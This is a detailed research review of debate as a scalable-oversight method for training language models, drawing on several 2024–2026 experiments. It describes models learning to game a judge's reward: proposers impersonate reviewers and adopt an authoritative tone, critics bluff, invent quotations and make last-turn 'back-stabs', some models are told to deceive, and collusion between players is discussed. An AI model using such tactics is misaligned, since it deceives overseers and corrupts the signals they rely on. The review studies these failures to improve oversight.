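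Obfuscation could arise even if the proposer does not set out to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who submits a change with all the logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but reviewers cannot easily say where, and the programmer may not know either. An AI agent could produce code like this by doing a large job badly. Training will then reinforce it if the judge treats "nobody has found a bug" as a sign of quality, because the giant function will beat clearer code whose bugs the critic can find.

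A good critic removes easy exploits, leaving the model to find others. But when Lyu and colleagues blocked a junk pattern, the exploits that replaced it were simple. Their result shows that exploitation can move, but not that it will reach arguments with flaws that nobody can locate.

In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving said that studies of debate and similar methods since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Their failure to report any is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. Irving also noted that the theory assumes the critic knows what the proposer knows. Otherwise, the proposer could hide a flaw whose location it knows, which is worse for the critic than a flaw that neither side can find.

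### Flaws that the critic finds but the judge does not credit

A flaw can also survive if the critic finds and explains it but the judge accepts the answer anyway. More searching by the critic would not help here. The judge has to understand the objection, or the critic has to explain it better.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes how a dishonest debater can keep making plausible but misleading arguments that take a long time to refute, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. In one of the paper's models, the answer is "yes" only if a whole set of facts holds, so the honest debater has to reveal every fact while the dishonest debater can avoid revealing any. If the debate is too short for the full list, the honest debater may lose despite knowing all the facts.

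Kenton and colleagues' game creates another obstacle because the judge decides only on the final answer. That answer can be correct even if the reasoning is flawed, so a judge who accepts that a step is wrong may still have to solve the problem independently to reach a verdict. This makes a critic who can point to a single step much less useful.

A developer could distinguish the two failures by asking the critic, outside the debate, whether the answer is wrong and where. If the critic names the right step but the judge still accepts the answer, the problem is with the judge or the rules. If the critic is sure the answer is wrong but cannot name a step, the argument may be obfuscated. If the critic believes the answer, it has been fooled along with the judge.

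The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained with correct answers was slow to learn to convince the judge, and it fits either of the first two descriptions. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn from. However, a critic can tell that a solution is wrong by solving the problem itself and getting a different answer, without finding the mistake. The researchers allowed for this in one of the prompts in their main experiments. They instructed a critic that could find no error not to concede, because "isolating the mistake is difficult", and to direct the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking.

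## What happened when models were trained with and without an opponent

Early attempts to train language models as debaters did not clearly help judges find the right answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first gain in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to argue about multiple-choice questions on short stories. The judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. In debate, two copies of the model defended different answers, one of them correct. In consultancy, a single copy defended one answer, which was correct half the time.

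Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training made no measurable difference. Debaters learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, whereas consultants came to quote less and repeat themselves. The debaters' win rates with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a different judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they were partly learning the quirks of one judge.

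However, refutation seems to have contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants side by side. Neither consultant had seen the other's speech. The judge was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for debate and 68 percent for a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. The researchers also told each model which answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether training improved the answers a model would choose for itself.

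### A stronger model trained against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer and tracked how often it was right. The model they trained was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This pairing imitates a future they consider likely, in which developers use one generation of models to judge the next. The judge solved 66.7 percent of the validation problems when it attempted them itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was evaluating a model that was better at math than it was.

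The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of them for training and half for validation. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded the proposer for matching them. That run gave a rough ceiling for what a perfect judge could achieve.

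The baseline had no critic, but its prompts still mentioned one. The proposer was told that an opponent would scrutinize its work, and the judge was told that this opponent was absent from the transcript but would win if the answer was wrong. So the benefit of debate cannot come merely from telling the two models to expect criticism. The debate runs added a length-limited critique but also changed some training settings, which matters for interpreting the results.

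### Measuring the judge

A judge's plain accuracy can be misleading. If 70 percent of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70 percent of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. Kenton and colleagues instead used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the verdicts track the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

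Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these along with 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The proposer's average reward is 0.71 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.74. Later in training, the proposer still gets 70 answers right, but the judge now accepts 69 of these and 24 of the wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.93, while the MCC falls to 0.33. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of exploitation. The MCC also falls when a critic wins by getting correct answers rejected, since those verdicts are false negatives.

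### Accuracy with and without an opponent

Without an opponent, the proposer's accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic as the opponent, the reward rose less, and validation accuracy levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and then held.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no opponent | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
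| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points. Training on the correct answers raised it by 4.7, so debate recovered about 45 percent of the gap. That percentage depends heavily on the single run with correct answers. If the true ceiling were at the lower end of its interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds.

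Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together. They also used the same data to choose each run's best stretch and to measure its accuracy, which favours a run that stays near its best for longer, because it has more chances of a lucky stretch. The agreement between the four debate runs is more reassuring, since they had similar peaks and training dynamics despite using different length limits or prompts for the critic.

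Debate's lack of a later decline in accuracy matters more than its two extra points. A developer who could measure accuracy would stop baseline training at its peak and lose little compared with debate. Without an answer key, the developer would not know when to stop. Under debate, the stopping point made little difference once accuracy had levelled off.

### What the proposer learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fill its solutions with commentary written as if by the judge or the absent opponent. Kenton and colleagues found this impersonation in about 90 percent of its outputs by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

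One late baseline solution answers a problem about a boss who puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, in order and at various times. The secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 must come first after lunch and that only the selection of letters left from 1 to 7 could vary, which gave 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. The proposer then wrote imaginary reviews in which the opponent could find no flaws and the judge found the argument easy to follow. The real judge accepted the answer.

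The assumption is wrong because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. A critic could have exposed the error by saying that letter 9 might already be typed, so an opponent should be able to remove this kind of exploit.

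The judge's weights never changed, but its evaluations became more superficial during training because the proposer learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's steps instead of testing them.

These habits also carried over to unfamiliar problems. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward than when correct answers determined it. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, that gap widened far more for the run rewarded for correct answers. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. A few exploitable training problems could therefore damage a model's behaviour far beyond those problems.

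With a critic, the only baseline exploits that remained late in training were the shortcuts and the occasional claim that a problem was flawed. In one example, the proposer had to minimize an expression and used a boundary value that no valid solution could reach. The critic pointed out that at this value the proposer's cubic equation had one real root instead of the three it needed. This objection was specific enough for the judge, a weaker model, to check. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the objection and rejected the answer.

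Kenton and colleagues based these observations on a partly automated reading of transcripts, and they acknowledge that they do not fully understand which exploits debate prevents. But accuracy against known answers is a separate check. It would have fallen if the proposer had switched to subtler exploits that made more of its final answers wrong, even if nobody reading the transcripts had noticed them.

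### A weaker judge and a third turn

The benefit of debate could disappear if the judge needs to solve the problem on its own. To test this, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words.

The judge's MCC held up worst with the proposer alone, better with a critic, and best with a critic and a rebuttal. Validation accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal gave almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, one critique was already enough to keep the MCC up, and adding a rebuttal brought no advantage.

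This result is encouraging for using debate with weak supervisors, but the transcripts are less encouraging. The critic often bluffed, and the proposer's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge's verdict on the first answer depends on both the critique and the rebuttal, so the extra turn may have helped partly because one side's bluster offset the other's.

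### Proposers told to deceive

Kenton and colleagues next instructed the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and convince the judge of a wrong answer. At first it complied, often clumsily. In one early solution, it showed that its method produced no answer, then gave 1,024 as the answer anyway. In another, it revealed that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning removed the behaviour. With or without a critic, accuracy started much lower than in the corresponding runs with ordinary instructions but reached a similar peak. With the standard judge, debate again protected accuracy and the MCC better than the baseline did. With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The judge's verdicts got worse, but peak accuracy was roughly the same as in ordinary debate.

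This probably happened because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than inventing a convincing error. The same reason would apply to the baseline, which also overcame its instructions before it learned to exploit the judge. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can override a prompt. It did not test a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training, which Kenton and colleagues leave for future work.

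### Fixes without an opponent

In the blog post on these experiments, Kenton and colleagues report that a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards ended up exploiting the judge in every setup, including two meant to help the judge.

In one preliminary test, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the better one. The comparison was meant to make a wrong solution look less convincing beside a correct one. Instead, exploitation developed faster than in the baseline, because the judge based its choices partly on factors other than correctness. The test had no separate validation set, so it provides little evidence about performance on new problems.

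In the other setup, the proposer had to divide its solution into short, numbered steps that the judge could check in turn. Accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the formatting rules left the model with less capacity for mathematics. The result suggests that dividing a solution into smaller steps may not be enough to protect a judge. But nobody questioned the steps or chose which one deserved attention, so this setup did not test the subclaim queries used in debate.

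### How much slower optimization could explain

The debate runs also trained the proposer less intensively. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's because training two players was less stable. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, and the rest trained critiques. Either change could delay exploitation even if the critic's arguments had no effect.

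Debate training may have progressed much more slowly than baseline training. If progress is proportional to the learning rate and the runs have equal length, a full debate run makes as much progress as the first quarter of a baseline run. If halving the proposer's share of the batch also halves its progress, a full debate run matches only the first eighth. The baseline's impersonation reached 90 percent of outputs later than either point, at 30 percent of training, so a baseline slowed by the same amount might have finished before impersonation became that common. The true slowdown is uncertain, partly because updates from the critic's turns also change the weights that both players share.

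The obvious control is a baseline with the lower learning rate and the smaller share of the batch, but Kenton and colleagues report no such run in the main text or appendices. Their extra experiments vary the amount of data, the judge and the format of the solutions. A milder version of the same concern applies to Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, because they lowered the learning rate only for the second round of debate training. They also tried a lower rate for consultancy, but dropped it because it did not raise the consultant's win rate.

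Evidence from programming tasks suggests that the learning rate can strongly affect whether a model learns to exploit loopholes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which a model could solve a coding problem properly or exploit a loophole, such as supplying its own lenient tests. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. In one group of ten runs, they cut the learning rate to less than half its usual value. Their simulator and a comparison using real runs both predicted the onset for this group with zero error. Since they assigned the final step to any run without an onset, probably none of the ten runs reached one.

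Deng and colleagues also found that sampling more answers per problem can make the onset earlier, so the smaller amount of proposer training in debate is a plausible cause of the delay. The problem orderings they chose with their simulator delayed the onset by 96.6 percent on average and raised accuracy before the onset by a relative 4.7 percent. Debate's higher peak in the mathematics experiment is a relative gain of 2.9 percent. A change in the training recipe could produce a gain of that size without an opponent, although the two experiments used very different models and tasks.

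The weakened-judge experiment does not remove the problem, because the games that protected the judge better also trained the first answer less. For each question, Kenton and colleagues chose one turn of the game at random and trained only on that turn. The first answer therefore got the whole batch in the baseline, about half of it with a critic, and about a third when there was also a rebuttal.

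The flat accuracy curve is harder to attribute to slower training. A constant slowdown stretches the overoptimization curve, so a run that takes four times as long to peak should also take four times as long to decline. Debate peaked at about 40 percent of training and continued for another 60 percent, to 2.5 times the number of steps it took to peak. On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, a model that has moved k times as far from its starting point as it had at the peak keeps

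k(1 − log k)

of its peak gain, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. If that distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, k is 2.5 and the model keeps only 21 percent of its gain. If it grows with the square root of the number of steps, k is about 1.6 and the model keeps 86 percent. The first decline would be impossible to miss, but the second would cost only about a point and a half of accuracy. This calculation assumes that Gao and colleagues' curve applies to an AI judge and that the learning rate does not shrink during the run.

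Some direct evidence also suggests that the debaters had stopped changing much. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics saved at slightly different points in training. Later proposers did better against a given critic for roughly the first 40 percent of the run, and later critics did better against a given proposer for about the first 25 percent. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and the two showed no clear sign of cycling between strategies. But each match paired versions only 5 percent of the run apart, so the comparison could have missed a slow drift toward exploitation.

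Gentler optimization does not always prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties that varied a hundredfold in strength, and none did. But a KL penalty restrains a model differently from a low learning rate, so their result doesn't show what a slower baseline would have done.

A fair comparison would use the same learning rate and the same amount of proposer training, and would continue the baseline for several times as many steps. It would also compare the models at equal distances from their starting point, because two runs at the same training step may have undergone very different amounts of optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes limits on the number of updates from limits on how far behaviour drifts, and notes that imposing one does not guarantee the other. For now, slower training probably explains some of the delay and could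 explain the small gain in peak accuracy, but it is a less natural explanation for the long plateau.

### Whether the judge's decline stopped

Kenton and colleagues say in their summary that debate maintained the judge's performance throughout training, but in their more detailed account they say that the MCC remained stable for much longer than in the baseline. The weakened-judge experiment supports the more cautious wording. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's did with one critique, but fell at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level.

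The MCC probably still fell under debate, but slowly enough that accuracy did not visibly drop. If that decline continues, accuracy should eventually fall too, and debate will have delayed overoptimization instead of stopping it. The MCC may also have leveled off at a lower value, since the debaters seemed to stop improving. Only longer runs could distinguish these outcomes. The protection also depends on the judge. With one critique, the weakened judge's MCC was much less robust than the standard judge's.

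### How far the result reaches

All of these runs used competition mathematics, where a solution has one short final answer and a judge can often check an objection with a little algebra. Kenton and colleagues expect a harder test when correctness is ambiguous or depends on values, because plausible arguments are then harder to tell from sound ones. Their measure also excludes the quality of the reasoning. The proposer was not penalized for the shortcuts that survived debate training whenever its final answer was right, but those shortcuts could be serious flaws in a proof or a safety analysis.

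The experiments are also limited because they used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind the leading models of late 2026. Those models may be able to construct subtler exploits and write better critiques. The judge and proposer came from the same family of models and had similar training, so the gap between them may not resemble the gap between a person and a much more capable AI. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its peak, and a developer who gave the critic separate weights would need twice the memory.

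For tasks with no answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training with small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge kept out of training. This would allow experiments on writing or open-ended research, but it would give up the check against known answers that these experiments had. A judge kept out of training can still be fooled, as happened to the gold-standard judge that Liu and colleagues used.

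## Whether the opponent learns to exploit the judge instead

The critic gains from every rejection, even of a correct answer, so training can teach it to bluff and exploit the judge it was meant to protect. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed this in an experiment reported in *Research Update*. Kenton and colleagues contrast that experiment with their own.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

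Wells and colleagues trained debaters based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on the harder questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and a frozen copy of the Qwen model in others. The researchers compared consultancy and training on the correct answers with two debate games:

- In the two-turn game, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds.
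- In the four-turn game, the proposer then writes a rebuttal and the critic has the last word.

Proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate games beat consultancy but fell short of training on the correct answers, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the runs reached similar accuracy. At the start of training, that judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, so a critic could help little.

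Meanwhile, in the four-turn game with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

Transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it was incomplete and fell short of a full proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the four-turn game, the critic also learned what they call a back-stab. It first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer had already used its only rebuttal and could not respond.

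The researchers blame two features of the game. The critic gains from every rejection and never from being honest, and it speaks last in both versions. They expect similar behaviour with other models and tasks. But each result comes from a single random seed, and they had spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for consultancy, so they don't firmly claim that debate is better. The evidence of judge hacking is stronger, because the hacking appeared with both judges and was plain in the transcripts.

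The choice of problems may have made bluffing worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, the critic has a wrong answer to expose in only 10 debates and can win the other 90 only by misleading the judge. If the proposer improves during training, the critic has fewer real errors to expose and gets more practice at bluffing.

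### The critic in the Google DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues ran into the same problem in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of critiques. The critic wrote longer and longer responses and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. They add in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They now think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default, unless the rules restrain the players.

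They kept critiques within 50 to 150 words by stating the limit in the prompt and cutting the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the visible critique, so the critic could reason privately at any length. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, which is more than 500 words of ordinary English.

Even with a limit, the critic became steadily less willing to admit that a solution was correct, conceding often early in training but rarely later. Under one prompt, the critic was an "Honest Broker" with a primary duty to the truth and was supposed to confirm correct solutions. Under another, it was supposed to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Kenton and colleagues found the same adversarial behaviour under both prompts after training.

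Some of that behaviour was useful. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but this seldom won a majority of the judge's verdicts. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

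In one debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x that made three logarithmic expressions consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of applying the test for a geometric sequence inconsistently when the first term was zero. The critic's bluff failed because the judge could do the mathematics, so it checked that case and saw that the proposer had handled it properly.

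The weakened judge was much easier to fool. Against it, the critic routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Its valid objections mostly concerned copying mistakes. The critic swayed the judge easily even though the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language and a warning that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions.

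This may also help explain the slow improvement of the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. It had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones, which the researchers think is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Rewarding honesty may therefore not be enough if the judge responds more readily to bluster.

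### The advantage of replying and of speaking last

Replying to a finished answer gives the critic an advantage even if the order of speeches biases nobody. The critic can search the whole solution for the point that will sound weakest to the judge, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues give this as the reason for the critic's advantage.

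Speaking last is a separate advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had debaters write each round's arguments simultaneously, because earlier work had found that letting one debater respond to the other within a round could bias judges towards the second speaker. They also repeated each debate with the order swapped. Wells and colleagues similarly propose that both players submit their final statements at the same time. This would prevent a back-stab from going unanswered, but the critic could still tailor its first attack to the proposer's solution.

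Giving the proposer the last word can help, but it risks letting the proposer exploit the judge instead. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, a final rebuttal from the proposer made the verdicts more reliable. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate using best-of-n sampling instead of training, found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming and visual puzzles. On proofs written in the formal language Lean, however, it lowered accuracy while raising the proposer's win rate, so the proposer had become better at defending wrong answers.

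### The case for a one-sided advocate

Kenton and colleagues argue in the blog post that the critic's honesty mostly does not matter, because developers deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who argues one side as strongly as possible. The protocol still works as intended when the critic lies, provided the proposer learns to give correct answers that survive the attack.

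On this view, a harsh judge is safer than a lenient one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the related point that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

Some of the training results support this argument. In Wells and colleagues' runs, the proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its correct solutions. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the weakened judge believed many of the arithmetic errors invented by a critic told to mislead it, but the proposer still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

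### When false critiques leave the ranking intact

The proposer can learn even from a judge that rejects most correct answers, because training depends on how answers compare. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each reward. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. An opponent's bluff that lowers every answer's reward by the same amount therefore has no effect on the proposer's training.

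Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, b the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and q the share of answers that are correct. The average reward is qa + (1 − q)b. On average, a correct answer then earns

(1 − q)(a − b)

more than the average, so the direction of training depends on whether a is larger than b. The table shows how different bluffs could affect a judge, including its MCC, when 80 percent of answers are correct.

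| Effect of the bluffs | a | b | a − b | Share of verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bluffs | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Every acceptance rate falls by 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Every acceptance rate halves | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| The judge rejects almost everything | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bluffs work best against correct answers | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

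When every acceptance rate falls by 0.30, the judge makes many more mistakes, but the gap between correct and incorrect answers stays the same, so the proposer learns as before. Halving the rates preserves the ranking but also halves the gap, which weakens the training signal.

If the judge rejects almost everything, correct answers still rank above wrong ones in theory, but the two will usually get identical verdicts. With eight verdicts per answer, as in Kenton and colleagues' runs, a correct answer and a wrong one will both receive eight rejections about 79 percent of the time, which leaves no difference for training to reinforce.

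The last row is the dangerous one because training now favours wrong answers. This could happen if correct solutions are long and careful while wrong ones rely on a slick shortcut, since a solution with 30 explicit steps gives the critic ten times as many places to allege a gap as one with three. The judge is right more often here than when it rejects almost everything, yet the effect on the proposer is worse. Elasky and colleagues' point about withheld rewards is therefore limited when training compares answers, because withholding reward from good answers makes bad ones look better.

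The MCC is a better warning than the share of right verdicts because it has the same sign as a − b. Wells and colleagues tracked the share of right verdicts, which can fall a long way without harming the proposer. But both measures pool verdicts from many questions, while training compares answers to the same question. A judge that accepts answers to easy problems and rejects answers to hard ones can have a positive MCC even if it can't rank two answers to the same problem.

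Wells and colleagues' results fit the second or third row, where the judge gets worse but the proposer still learns. Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits look more like the last two, since the critic won almost every debate. If the judge had merely rejected everything, accuracy should have stalled. Instead it collapsed, which suggests that the ranking had reversed, or that the proposer had started to put persuasion ahead of mathematics to survive the critic's attacks. Kenton and colleagues do not publish enough detail about these preliminary runs to tell which.

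### What is lost when bluffing pays

The advocate argument also depends on the critic continuing to look for real flaws. Suppose the critic can find the flaw in a wrong answer in half of its attempts, and an accurate explanation of the flaw persuades the judge 90 percent of the time. If a bluff works 20 percent of the time, searching for the flaw and bluffing only when the search fails raises the critic's average reward by 0.35 over bluffing every time. If a bluff works 85 percent of the time, searching adds only 0.025, so the reward gives the critic little incentive to develop or maintain its skill at finding flaws.

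A critic that makes the same accusation against every answer gives the judge no information. The judge can tell good answers from bad ones only as well as it could alone, so debate becomes consultancy with a harsher judge. The proposer can then go back to giving answers with flaws the judge misses, even though the critic is still winning debates.

A frozen judge cannot learn from earlier debates that this critic always objects, so bluffing does not hurt the critic's credibility in later ones. A human attorney who did the same would eventually lose credibility. False claims can still hurt the critic within a single critique. Arcadia Alignment ran its debaters without private reasoning, and they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then, the judge was less inclined to believe the critic.

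A critic that bluffs can still be useful. In Kenton and colleagues' weakened-judge runs, accuracy was higher with the bluffing critic than with no critic, perhaps because its valid objections preserved some of the ranking. But copying mistakes are easy to find, and the same critic might help much less if the proposer's remaining errors were subtle.

Word limits reduce bluffing but, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, they may also block substantive critiques. The critic's objection to the boundary value in the minimization problem fit within 100 words because the judge could do the supporting algebra. A flaw that takes 300 words to explain does not fit, and a short summary of it may look like a bluff. The proposer would then have an incentive to favor errors that take longer to explain than the limit allows. These errors differ from obfuscated arguments because the critic knows where the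 error is but lacks the space to demonstrate it.

The critic's honesty also matters if developers use the whole debate after deployment. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could occasionally run a debate to catch undesirable behaviour in a model trained this way. Developers would then rely on the judge's verdict, and a critic that had learned to get correct answers rejected would cause many false alarms.

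Kenton and colleagues want to reduce exploitation during training partly because a model rewarded for it might become more willing to misbehave elsewhere. If one model plays both proposer and critic, rewarding it for inventing quotations as the critic could have a similar effect. Their experiments measured the accuracy of the proposer's answers, and they leave the effects of debate training on deception to future work.

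Human judges are also vulnerable to these tactics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two AI systems. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. These changes moved judgments towards the manipulated side, whether it was right or wrong, by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2).

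The study was too small to establish the effect of any one tactic. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average does not describe ordinary rhetoric. But training would select tactics in much the same way, by keeping those that work on the judge.

### The assumption that the players do not collude

The argument for tolerating a critic that lies applies only to lies told against the proposer. If the critic helps the proposer by accepting a wrong answer or deliberately raising a weak objection, the judge may be worse off than with no critic. Kenton and colleagues therefore assume that their models do not collude at the start of training.

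The rewards are meant to discourage the players from starting to collude later. If both got into the habit of going easy on each other, a critic that broke the habit and exposed a flaw would immediately earn more, so training should reinforce the attack. Concessions declined during their runs, which is consistent with this but does not show what would happen with models that could recognize each other and deliberately sacrifice reward. If developers already suspect they have such models, the advocate argument no longer applies.

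### Changing the critic's reward

Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. If the same judge decides whether the proposer is right, a persuasive proposer could get accurate critiques punished, and the critic might learn to stay silent about errors that are hard to prove. Wells and colleagues are unsure whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or just lead to subtler failures.

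Another option is to let the critic agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues did this with untrained critics on programming and logic tasks. Debate helped in three of their five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected correct answers about as often. A critic that is free to agree can therefore help without making the judge too harsh. However, these critics were not training against the judge. When Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary training runs, the results were no better than with no opponent.

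Where correct answers are available, developers can penalize false criticism directly. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a reward based on what happens to an answer after criticism. The largest bonus is for turning a wrong answer into a correct one, and the largest penalty is for turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Leaving a correct answer alone earns a smaller bonus, so the critic can earn reward without finding fault. Failing to fix a wrong answer brings only a small penalty, to avoid encouraging blind revisions.

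*Critique-RL* (2025) reports that critics trained only with indirect rewards, such as whether a second model's revised answer was correct, could become too conservative or too aggressive. Conservative critics encouraged the second model to keep its answers, while aggressive ones led it to fix more errors but also to change more correct answers to wrong ones. Developers could use these rewards only on problems with known answers, and would have to hope that the critic showed the same restraint on other problems.

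Incentives that are better in theory may also fail in training. *When Debate Fails* describes an experiment with a more elaborate protocol, in which an opponent called the estimator assesses the proposer's claims. The researchers carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the trained models still learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information.

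## Whether a trained opponent is needed, or one critique and a better judge suffice

Training an opponent is expensive, and the opponent may learn to bluff. A third view of debate is that it helps because a capable model gives the judge useful information, and that it matters little whether that model adapts to the proposer. If so, developers do not need to train an opponent. They could ask an off-the-shelf model for one critique of each answer, or use a better judge. An untrained critic would not learn to make false accusations, because it is not rewarded for them.

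Arnesen and colleagues' stories experiment fits this view. Their judge did almost as well with speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments as with a debate.

However, a frozen critic and a judge together still act as one fixed scorer, though probably one with fewer errors than the judge alone. The average score an answer earns still depends only on the question and the answer. If every fixed source of reward eventually fails under enough training, this one will too, but it could still be good enough if it fails late.

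### Selecting answers instead of training

The best evidence for the third view comes from Arcadia Alignment, whose best-of-n experiments separate the effect of adding a critic from the effect of making the critic try harder. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct. The researchers then strengthen the players by selecting from these samples, without changing any weights:

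1. A critic of strength m draws m critiques of a solution and uses the one that lowers the judge's score the most.
2. The value of a solution is its average score against such a critic.
3. A proposer of strength n draws n solutions and submits the one with the highest value.
4. The researchers check how often the submitted solution is correct.

They can calculate the result of steps 1 and 3 exactly. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the proposer submits the one in place r with probability

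(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The best of 50 solutions therefore has a 2 percent chance of selection when n is 1 and about an 18 percent chance when n is 10.

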